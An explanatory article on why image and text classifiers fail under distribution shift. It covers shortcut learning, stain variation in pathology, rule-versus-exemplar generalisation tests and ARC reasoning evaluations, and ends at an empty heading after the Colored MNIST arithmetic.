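# Why classifiers fail when surface conditions change, and what can be done about it

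## Classifiers, concepts and surface conditions

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a passage of text, and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for how well the input fits that label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers using examples that people have already labelled. A classifier can label almost every new image correctly under the conditions its examples came from, then fail when the lighting or background changes, even if a person would hardly notice the difference. Researchers study this problem under the names distribution shift, domain shift and out-of-distribution generalisation. Hospitals encounter it when they buy software trained on another hospital's images.

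### Concept and surface condition

The concept is the category that a classifier should recognise, such as "cow". A surface condition is a property of the input that can change without changing the right answer, such as whether the cow is standing in a meadow or on a beach, or which camera took the picture.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore do well in training by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on sand. Real networks make this mistake, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which also mentions the reverse error, in which a network detects a herd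 of grazing sheep on an empty green hillside.

Whether something in an image is the concept or a surface condition depends on the task. For a program that sorts holiday pictures by landscape, the beach is the concept and the cow is a surface condition. It is impossible to determine from the pixels alone which of the two the developer had in mind.

### How training fits a classifier

Training needs a measure of how wrong a classifier is. Let $x$ stand for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $f(x)$ for the classifier's output. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ turns each prediction into a penalty, and the simplest one charges 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over $n$ training examples is the empirical risk:

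$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train, looks for the classifier with the lowest $\hat{R}$ among all those the network could implement. With the 0-or-1 loss, a classifier that mislabels 3 of 100 training photographs has an empirical risk of 0.03. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Networks use this smoother loss because training makes small changes to their adjustable numbers in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a small change usually leaves the number of mistakes the same.

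What a developer wants, of course, is a low loss on inputs that nobody has seen yet. That quantity is the true risk,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

the expected loss over the whole population $P$ of inputs and labels. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole population. ERM uses the training average as a stand-in, as *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online deep-learning textbook, explains. The stand-in is a reasonable one so long as the training examples come from the same $P$ as the inputs the classifier will meet later. Nothing in either formula separates the animal from the grass. If a rule about grass and a rule about cows give the same average loss, ERM has no reason to prefer the second.

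### What a random split measures

Developers test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training, usually chosen at random. This catches one kind of failure, in which a network has only memorised its training examples and so does badly on the rest.

Shuffling makes the training and test examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Using the test score to predict performance in use relies on the i.i.d. assumption that future inputs will be drawn from that distribution too. If the conditions change, the score provides little information about how well the classifier will perform.

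Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had been using position. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no i.i.d. test can distinguish between them.

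In a more serious example from the textbook section, a company added images from a game engine to the training data for a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

Shuffling can also destroy useful information. MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was built from images that different writers produced under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the images so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this discards evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

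### Kinds of distribution shift

The source is the set of conditions that supplied the training data, and the target is the set of conditions in which people use the classifier. A distribution shift is any difference between the two in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which gives the probability of every pairing of an input $X$ with a label $Y$. Probability theory allows two ways of factoring it:

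$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here $P(X)$ says how often each input occurs and $P(Y)$ how often each class occurs. $P(Y \mid X)$ gives the probability of each label for a given input, and $P(X \mid Y)$ describes what the inputs of a given class look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, sorts shifts by the factor that changes:

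- In a **covariate shift**, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. A road camera delivers darker images at dusk, and a pedestrian in them is still a pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes changes of brightness and contrast this way.
- In a **label shift**, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. A clinic sees more influenza in January than in June, but influenza causes the same symptoms in both months.
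- In a **concept shift**, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so the right label for one picture depends on where the question comes up. Many authors call this concept drift.

Every method has to assume something about what stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Unlabelled pictures from the target would look just like those from the source, so no method could use them to detect the change, let alone correct it.

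A covariate shift leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged, so it would not harm a classifier that had learned $P(Y \mid X)$ for every possible input. ERM does not guarantee that a classifier learns this, because the training loss does not depend on how the classifier handles images unlike any in the source data. Its behaviour on those images depends instead on the network's design and the rule it happened to learn.

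Real changes of setting also tend to mix these kinds of shift. A second hospital may use a different scanner and have a higher proportion of patients with cancer. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that critics have found covariate shift alone and label shift alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a type of shift that includes both.

### Coloured digits

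In a simple laboratory case, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red or green and trained a classifier to label each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The shape of the digit is the concept and its colour is the surface condition. In the training data, one colour goes mostly with the low digits and the other with the high ones, and in the test data the pairing is reversed. Because the experimenter sets every probability, anyone can work out by hand how well a rule based on colour or on shape will do.

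Strictly speaking, swapping the colours in this case is a concept shift, because it changes $P(Y \mid X)$. The experimenters deliberately made some labels wrong and tied the colour to the recorded label, so colour helps to predict the label even when the shape is known. If every recorded label matched the digit's shape, the shape alone would determine the label, and swapping the colours would be a covariate shift.

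### Stained tissue

In pathology, the surface condition is the dye used to stain tissue. To diagnose a cancer, a pathologist looks at a very thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. Most tissue is nearly transparent, so the laboratory stains it first, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin binds to structures such as the DNA in cell nuclei and turns them blue, while eosin turns the cytoplasm around the nucleus and most connective tissue fibres shades of pink, orange and red, as *Semi-Supervised Nests of Melanocytes Segmentation Method Using Convolutional Autoencoders* describes. A scanner then converts the slide into a digital image that a classifier can process.

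Stained tissue slides never come out quite the same colour. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, attribute the differences to dye formulation, light exposure, storage conditions and the imaging properties of each scanner. Colours vary from day to day even within one laboratory. In an experiment reported in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, the ratio of haematoxylin to eosin in the same tissue differed by 0.47% on average between slides stained on the same day, and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days.

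Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, followed three staining machines of the same model running the same protocol in one clinical laboratory. Over five days, the amount of stain varied by 23% to 30% (standard deviation as a share of the mean). They measured the stain on a strip of absorbent film, whose colour varied more than that of liver tissue in a separate test, so the variation on real slides is probably lower.

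In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one case of each of 14 types of soft tissue tumour, cut neighbouring slices from a single block of each, and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining. Slices of the same tumour stained by different laboratories clearly differed in hue, contrast and saturation, even when a single scanner digitised them all.

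It is less clear whether the dye or the scanner contributes more. When Chai and colleagues plotted the stain colours of these slides, the points grouped mainly by scanner. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) analysed Ochi and colleagues' images in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. They found that the contrast between the two dyes' colours varied more with the staining protocol, while stain intensity varied slightly more with the scanner. The choice of slides may explain part of the disagreement, because Ochi and colleagues chose their stainings from 64 candidates to be far apart in colour, whereas the British laboratories followed their ordinary routines.

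The scanner's effect is easier to isolate than the stain's, because a laboratory can scan one slide many times but cannot stain one slice in several ways. The *SCORPION* dataset (2025) contains images of 48 slides, each scanned by five scanners. The five images of a region show the same stained tissue with the same diagnosis, so any difference between them comes from the scanner.

Pathologists cope with variation in stain because human vision is good at compensating for it, as Dunn and colleagues point out. But according to *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project*, staining quality can affect the diagnosis, for instance when too much eosin obscures the nuclei. Stain colour therefore counts as a surface condition only while the tissue stays readable.

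### Measuring performance

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, which equals one minus the average 0-1 loss. It is easy to misread because it averages over the whole test set.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs: 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. A classifier that uses only the ground to tell the animals apart is 90% accurate. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of photographs that share a class and surface condition. Here it is 0%, because the classifier labels every cow on sand as a camel. Arjovsky and colleagues set the similar but more demanding goal of minimizing the largest risk, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $e$ ranges over all related conditions, including those nobody has sampled. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups in the test set, and it requires someone to have recorded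 the surface condition of each image.

A breakdown by class alone can reveal a lot. Chai and colleagues trained a conventional network, ResNet50, on slides from one hospital. Its accuracy averaged 0.82 across 14 tumour types on other slides from that hospital, but 0.47 on a collection stained mostly elsewhere. The standard deviation of accuracy between tumour types rose from 0.09 to 0.31. The second collection came from different patients as well as different laboratories, so staining may not explain the whole drop.

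Many medical classifiers output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. The AUC (area under the curve) measures such a classifier without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two slides with tumours score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy slides score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The tumour slide scores higher in five of the six pairs of a tumour slide and a healthy one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

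Now suppose a paler stain halves every score. The slides stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier used to find one of the two tumours and now finds neither. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, because a model can keep its AUC across stains while its scores shift in ways that matter in the clinic.

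## Learning from rules and learning from examples

A classifier trained by empirical risk minimisation learns from labelled examples alone, so it can learn that grass is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow only if the examples happen to show it. A biology student can learn this from a definition of a cow, because if the definition does not mention grass, the student has no reason to consider it.

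The student learns top-down. Top-down learning starts from a general rule, supplied by a teacher or derived from other knowledge, and applies it to cases. Bottom-up learning starts from cases and extracts their regularities. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between knowledge-informed methods, which look in the data for evidence of an explicit theory, and statistical methods, which infer a model of a population from a sample. Knowledge-informed methods can generalise from a few examples, and people can inspect the rules they use, but they work only where somebody can write down a theory with reasonable effort. Statistical methods need no theory and can handle very complex data, but there is little reason to expect them to work outside the range of their training examples.

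### Deriving a rule from one example

In the 1980s several research groups wrote programs that learned a general rule from a single example by first working out why the example belonged to the concept. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, brought these programs under one method. One of their illustrations is the problem of deciding when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with four pieces of information:

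- A definition of the concept. It is safe to stack $x$ on $y$ if $y$ is not fragile or if $x$ is lighter than $y$.
- One example, a red box standing on a blue end table. The description gives the box a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and it also names the owners of the two objects.
- A domain theory, which is a set of background rules. Weight is volume times density, an object is lighter than another if its weight is the smaller number, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
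- A restriction on the answer. The learned rule may use only properties that are easy to check, such as volume, density or the type of object. Without this restriction the original definition would already count as a correct answer, and there would be nothing to learn.

The program first proves that the example fits the definition. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The object underneath is an end table, so it weighs 5. The box is lighter than the table, so stacking it there is safe.

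Next the program works backwards through the proof, from the conclusion to the facts, and replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the step would still hold. This leaves the rule

$$\text{volume}(x)\times\text{density}(x) < 5 \;\text{ and }\; y \text{ is an end table} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it is safe to stack } x \text{ on } y.$$

The number 5 stays in the rule because it came from the background rule about end tables. The colours and the owners are left out because no step of the proof used them. The rule is therefore invariant to colour, meaning that its output does not change when the colour does. It gives the same answer for a green box on a white table, although the program has never had an example of either.

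However, the resulting rule is narrow. It covers only end tables and omits the other half of the definition, which allows a heavy object on top of a sturdy one. The same thing happens when the program learns what a cup is from one cup with a handle. The derived rule requires an upward-pointing hollow, a flat bottom, a handle and a light weight. It correctly leaves out colour, but it also excludes a foam cup that people hold by its sides.

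### A network given the same example

Suppose that the simplest possible neural network receives the same box and table. It has five inputs: whether the box is red (1 for yes), whether the table is blue (1), whether the lower object is an end table (1), the box's volume (1) and its density (0.1). The network multiplies each input $x_j$ by an adjustable coefficient $c_j$, adds up the results to get a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability that the stack is safe, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. All the coefficients start at zero, so $p$ starts at 0.5. With the logarithmic loss, one training step on a safe example changes each coefficient by

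$$\Delta c_j = \eta\,(1-p)\,x_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 1, the coefficients for red, blue, end table and volume all rise to 0.5, and the one for density rises to 0.05. Redness gains as much as the fact that the lower object is an end table, because the formula depends only on the size of each input and not on what made the stack safe.

After this step, the network gives the original stack a 0.88 probability of being safe. The probability drops to 0.73 for the same box and table in other colours. If the red box had a density of 11, it would weigh more than twice as much as the table, yet the probability would rise to 0.93. The network was trained on no unsafe stacks, so it could not learn that a denser box makes a stack less safe.

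More examples would help if safe and unsafe stacks came in every colour, because training would then push the colour coefficients down about as often as up, and they would stay near zero. But the data would have to contain that variation, whereas the explanation-based program needed only one red box. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program was also given a definition and some physics. In real networks, some features also gain influence faster than others, as the next section explains.

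Mitchell and his co-authors saw the same weakness in the example-based programs of their time. Many rules fit any set of examples, so such a program needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. A common bias was to try simple features before complex ones. A program with that bias would have to work through a vast number of simple, irrelevant features before reaching the product of volume and density.

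A more serious limitation of explanation-based learning, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, is that whatever the program learns already follows from its domain theory. Such learning can still be useful. The best strategy in chess follows from the rules, but someone who knows the rules still has to learn it. Most real tasks, however, lack a good enough theory. No theory of economics can prove why a particular share price doubled. Similarly, pathologists have criteria for recognising tumours, but no theory lets a program prove a diagnosis from the pixels of a slide. The theory of chess is complete, but proving that an opening move is good would take far too long. A theory can also contradict itself, as the stacking rules do if someone measures an end table and finds that its volume times its density is not 5.

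### Rules and exemplars in psychology

Psychologists have long studied a related contrast in how people sort things into categories. In rule-based categorisation, a person uses the fewest features that separate the categories. In exemplar-based categorisation, the person compares the new item with remembered examples on many or all of its features. Experiments have found both in people, according to *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022). The two can be seen as the ends of a scale that measures how many features a decision uses.

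Ilievski and colleagues point out that people tend to learn explicit rules when they can put the relevant features into words, and rely on similarity otherwise. Context also affects how people classify things. In work by the linguist William Labov, the same vessel could count as a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether the setting suggested soup or flowers.

Neither approach is always better. A rule carries over to new combinations of features, which is what a classifier needs when the stain or the lighting changes. But a rule applied everywhere fails on exceptions, and natural data often contain a long tail of rare cases that a comparison with stored examples would handle better.

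### A test that separates rules from exemplars

Dasgupta and her co-authors turned this psychology into a test for trained models. In their introductory version, objects differ in colour and shape, but colour alone determines the label, with green objects called "dax" and purple ones "fep". Shape is a distractor here, as colour is in the coloured digits. Every learner is tested on the same item, a green circle, whose correct label is "dax", and only the training examples differ between learners.

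| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either label | either label |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either label |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner picks up more easily. People usually rely on shape and would answer "fep". In the zero-shot condition, the training examples include no circles and only colour separates the two examples, so both kinds of learner get the test right.

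Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the zero-shot examples. The rule "purple means fep" already covers this example, so it should not affect a learner that follows the rule. But it has a large effect on a learner that works by similarity, because the green circle now shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, and the two similarities cancel out.

Two measures summarise the results. Let $A_{CC}$, $A_{ZS}$ and $A_{PE}$ be a model's accuracy on the missing combination after training in the cue-conflict, zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions. Then

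$$\text{feature-level bias} = A_{CC} - 0.5, \qquad \text{exemplar-versus-rule propensity} = A_{ZS} - A_{PE}.$$

A positive feature-level bias means the model learns the relevant feature more easily than the distractor, and a negative one means the opposite. The propensity is 0 for a perfect rule-follower and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the idealised exemplar-based learner in the table. Subtracting from the zero-shot score matters because a model might fail simply by never learning the relevant feature, which the zero-shot condition would reveal.

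Hospital data can easily have the partial-exposure layout. Suppose hospital A supplies slides with and without tumours, while hospital B, whose stain is pinker, supplies only healthy ones. The missing combination is then a tumour slide from hospital B, which resembles A's tumour slides in tissue and B's healthy slides in colour.

#### Checking the measure on models with known behaviour

To check that the propensity measures what it should, Dasgupta and her co-authors applied it to two kinds of model whose behaviour they knew in advance. They represented each combination of features as a cloud of points in a plane, centred 3 units left or right of the origin and 3 units above or below it. The horizontal position determined the class, the vertical position was the distractor, and they tested the models on the top right cloud.

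Linear logistic regression separates the classes with a straight line. In both the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions, a vertical line through the middle divides the training clouds correctly and puts the test cloud in the right class. The model's propensity was zero, as expected for a rule-based model.

A Gaussian process with a radial kernel predicts a point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to nearer ones. In the zero-shot condition, the test cloud is 6 units from the cloud with the right label and about 8.5 from the one with the wrong label. Partial exposure adds a cloud with the wrong label that is also 6 units away, so distance no longer favours the right label. The Gaussian process had a high propensity, which rose further when the model relied more on closer neighbours.

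They could also change where a model fell on the scale. Giving the logistic regression the product of the two coordinates as an extra input raised its propensity above zero. Adding L1 regularisation, a penalty that drives unneeded coefficients to exactly zero, brought it back down. A small neural network fell between the linear model and the Gaussian process, and wider networks scored higher than narrow ones.

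#### Film reviews

The next test used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. A small LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, was trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and is equally common in both classes.

In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained "film", and the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews, all of which contained it. In the partial-exposure condition, "film" appeared in half of the training reviews of one class and in none of the other class. Accuracy on test reviews of the other class that contained the word fell to 30.1%. In the cue-conflict condition, where "film" predicted the label perfectly in training, accuracy was 19.7%.

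The propensity is therefore 0.54, slightly more than the idealised exemplar-based learner would score, and 30.1% is well below chance. Similarity alone would produce a tie, so something else must be making the network favour the wrong answer. The cue-conflict result suggests the reason is that a single word is easier to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. The network did learn something about sentiment, since it did better with partial exposure than in the cue-conflict condition.

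#### Faces

CelebA is a large collection of face photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "male", "blond" and "mouth open". Dasgupta and her colleagues trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, on six pairs of these attributes. Partial exposure was never reliably better than zero-shot training and was often worse. The gap was larger when the distractor was the easier attribute to learn, but it remained when the two were equally easy. Using deeper or wider networks made no difference.

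Blond men are rare in CelebA, so the researchers used them as the missing combination. A network trained to label faces as male or not classified 60.2% of blond men correctly when its training data included blond women, and 75.1% when it did not. When the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy on blond men was 49.8% with men of other hair colours in the training data and 68.2% without them.

This result is odd because it means a classifier can do better on a rare group after its developers discard data about a neighbouring one. The same reasoning suggests that leaving out the healthy slides from hospital B might sometimes help. But the protocol keeps the total number of training examples fixed, so it does not show what happens when discarding a group also shrinks the training set. A developer also needs to know the surface condition of each image to choose what to discard.

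The correlation that partial exposure creates between the distractor and the label (a coefficient of 0.58) does not by itself explain most of the drop. When Dasgupta et al. trained models on other mixtures with the same coefficient, most of the drop disappeared. In the CelebA version of these mixtures, the distractor was present in 82.5% of one class and 25% of the other, so a quarter of the second class consisted of the combination used in the test. The coefficient does not show how many examples of each combination a dataset contains, so a developer assessing a dataset's risk should count those as well.

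### Where rules fail

The stacking program received its example as symbols, including a statement that the box was red, so somebody had already done the work of perception. To apply a rule to camera images, a computer must evaluate predicates such as "is red" or "is an end table" from pixels, and surface conditions affect that evaluation too.

Suppose a sorting machine uses a rule to pick out red balls. In a simple model of a camera, the reading in each colour channel is the strength of the light in that channel multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. Suppose a ball reflects 80% of red light and 10% each of green and blue. Under white light of strength 1 in every channel, the readings are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so red makes up 80% of the total. A programmer might sensibly define "red" as any share above 60%. Under a bluish light with red, green and blue strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 1,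 the readings become 0.16, 0.06 and 0.10, the red share falls to 50%, and the machine misses the ball. Under a reddish light with strengths of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, a white wall has a red share of 67% and passes the test for a red ball.

The rule "pick out red balls" is still correct in both cases, but the machine fails. A written rule that classified tissue by counting dark blue nuclei would fail in the same way when a laboratory used less haematoxylin.

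Ilievski and colleagues call this a problem of grounding, which means connecting a model's terms to raw sensor data. They also list sensitivity to noise as a difficulty of knowledge-informed methods. Hand-written and purely symbolic systems became known for being brittle, because they worked on the cases their designers had foreseen and failed on others. Cognitive scientists proposed neural networks partly to avoid this brittleness. Compared with a network, a rule therefore protects against surface conditions it does not mention, but only if those conditions also don't affect whatever evaluates the rule's terms.

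### Rule-following in trained networks

Training on examples can also produce behaviour that follows a rule, which further weakens the contrast between learning from rules and learning from examples. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It tested separately how transformers generalize from their weights, the numbers set by training, and from their context, the material in the current input.

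The artificial inputs each had two halves. The first half was of type A or B, and the second was of type X or W. The model received AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and was then tested on BX. A rule based on the first half gives BX the same label as BW, but comparing whole inputs gives a tie, because BX shares one half with AX and the other with BW.

The transformer followed the rule completely when the examples were part of its training and so stored in its weights. When the examples appeared only in the context, the same type of network split its answers between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. But after training on sequences that only a rule could solve, the transformer also applied rules to new examples in its context.

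Chan and colleagues then tested language models already trained on web text, using words for colours and shapes as the inputs and nonsense words as the labels. A model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was partly rule-based in context. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters were less rule-based, and the smallest behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that language has a rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up.

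The result for weights is hard to reconcile with the film reviews and the faces, where networks also stored what they learned in their weights but were far from rule-based. The studies used different types of network and different inputs. Chan and colleagues made the two halves of each input equally easy to learn, while a face or a review has no such balance. But the faces showed some exemplar bias even when the two attributes were equally easy to learn, so balance cannot fully explain the difference. Dasgupta and colleagues do not know which properties of a model produce the bias. The result for weights therefore cannot be assumed to hold for all trained networks.

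A network's design can also supply a rule. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filter at every position of the input. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes convolutional networks that could generalise to test data that shared no features with the training data. In one task, the networks had to distinguish ABB sequences from ABA sequences whatever words filled the slots, so they could not have solved it by using similarity between words.

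#### Which rule did the model follow?

Most tests of reasoning check only the answer, which a model can get right by using an unintended rule. Several studies of this problem use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The choice of digit for each colour is arbitrary, so it is a surface condition.

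In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve 480 simple puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside", and to state their rule as well as produce the grid. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form when it could run code, and people solved 73.0% in picture form. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave.

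In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

In a small follow-up, the same researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The puzzles were otherwise identical, so a model that had learned only the intended rules would have been just as accurate. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from about 23% to 15% on a harder set.

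The pattern reversed when o3 saw the puzzles as images. It produced the right grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The model often had the right rule but could not apply it, partly because it misjudged the size of the grid. As with the red balls, a rule is of little use to a system that misreads its input.

Models released since then solve most of the original ARC puzzles, so newer tests require more than one answer per puzzle. *PotARCin*, by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), requires a model to use each rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether new examples obey it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The three proprietary models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. For all five models tested, the share of puzzles on which a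 model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share for which it produced the right grid.

Some of that gap exists because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But when a model wrote a correct program for the rule and then made a mistake in another test, its mistaken answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. So in most of these cases the model had a correct rule and did not apply it. The tests mostly used low reasoning effort, and stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap may well be different today.

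In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles around 16 concepts, tested models with public weights on them, and examined the models' internals. Each puzzle has ten test grids, and a model that had found the general rule and could apply it reliably would solve all ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

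The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of different puzzles. Puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to cluster together even when their rules and scenes differed greatly. The clusters did not follow the concepts that the puzzles were designed around, such as "inside and outside". The models had formed abstractions from examples, but not necessarily the ones the test designers intended.

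### Combining rules and networks

A neuro-symbolic system uses neural networks for perception and explicit rules for reasoning. One well-known example is the neuro-symbolic concept learner, which Jiayuan Mao, Jiajun Wu, Joshua Tenenbaum and others developed at MIT, IBM and DeepMind. Robohub's *Teaching machines to reason about what they see* (2019) describes how the learner answers questions about pictures of simple objects.

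The system has a perception module and a language module, both made of neural networks, and a reasoning module. The perception module finds the objects in the picture and represents each one separately. The language module translates the question into a short program. For "What shape is the red object left of the green cube?", the program would find the green cube, select the objects to its left, keep the red one and return its shape. The reasoning module runs the program on the objects. When the answer is wrong, training adjusts the system.

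The system learns what "red" and "cube" mean from pictures paired with questions and answers, without anyone programming the definitions. It starts with single objects and moves on to relations between several. It used 5,000 pictures and 100,000 questions, while other models used 70,000 pictures and 700,000 questions, and its answers were at least as good.

Such a system treats colour and shape as separate concepts, so a new combination of the two should cause less trouble than it does for an exemplar-based network. Wu gives a pink elephant as an example of what ordinary networks find hard. But the part that recognises "red" is itself a classifier trained on examples. If the light changes and that part misclassifies a red cube as purple, the program will run correctly on a false description. The experiment used pictures from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, and in 2019 the team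 was still working on real photographs.

An earlier type of hybrid, the neural module network, had already shown that the learned parts can be the weak point. These systems assemble a separate network for each question from reusable pieces. *Toward human-level concept learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers rearranged a set of questions about photographs so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test. Every system they tried lost accuracy, including the neural module networks. The likely cause was the LSTM that processed the questions, which had learned which answers were common for each type of question.

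## Why a classifier learns the colour instead of the shape

In Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task that Arjovsky and colleagues built, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A network with the lowest possible training error must therefore rely on colour. Networks also rely on colour or background in tasks where shape alone would always give the right answer, and researchers still disagree about why.

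### The arithmetic of Colored MNIST

The researchers made each image in three steps:

1. They gave the digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped that label with probability 0.25. The result is the recorded label, which the network has to predict.
3. They picked the colour that goes with the recorded label (red for 1, green for 0) and then swapped it with a probability that differed between datasets. The probability was 0.2 in the first training set, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set.

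Shape therefore predicts the recorded label 75% of the time in all three sets. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but 10% of the time in the test set.

The colour swap in step 3 doesn't depend on whether step 2 flipped the label, so the probabilities multiply. For the training images as a whole:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
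| **Shape right** | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| **Shape wrong** | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

Colour and shape point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 21.25% of the training images, and the reverse is true in 11.25%. In the rest, both point to the same label, so the best rule on the training data is to follow colour alone. This rule is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

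A network that uses both cues cannot be more accurate than one that uses colour alone, because it would still have to follow colour whenever the two conflict. Shape can only affect its confidence. With the logarithmic loss, the ideal network would assign its answer a probability of about 94% when the cues agree (63.75/67.5) and 65% when they don't (21.25/32.5). More images of the same kind would only make these estimates more precise.

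Colour is the better rule because the researchers flipped some of the labels. When colour and shape predict different labels, following colour is better if colour is right more often than shape. If the researchers had flipped fewer than 15% of the labels, shape would have been right more than 85% of the time, more often than colour, and the best rule on the training data would have been shape.

### What the trained networks scored

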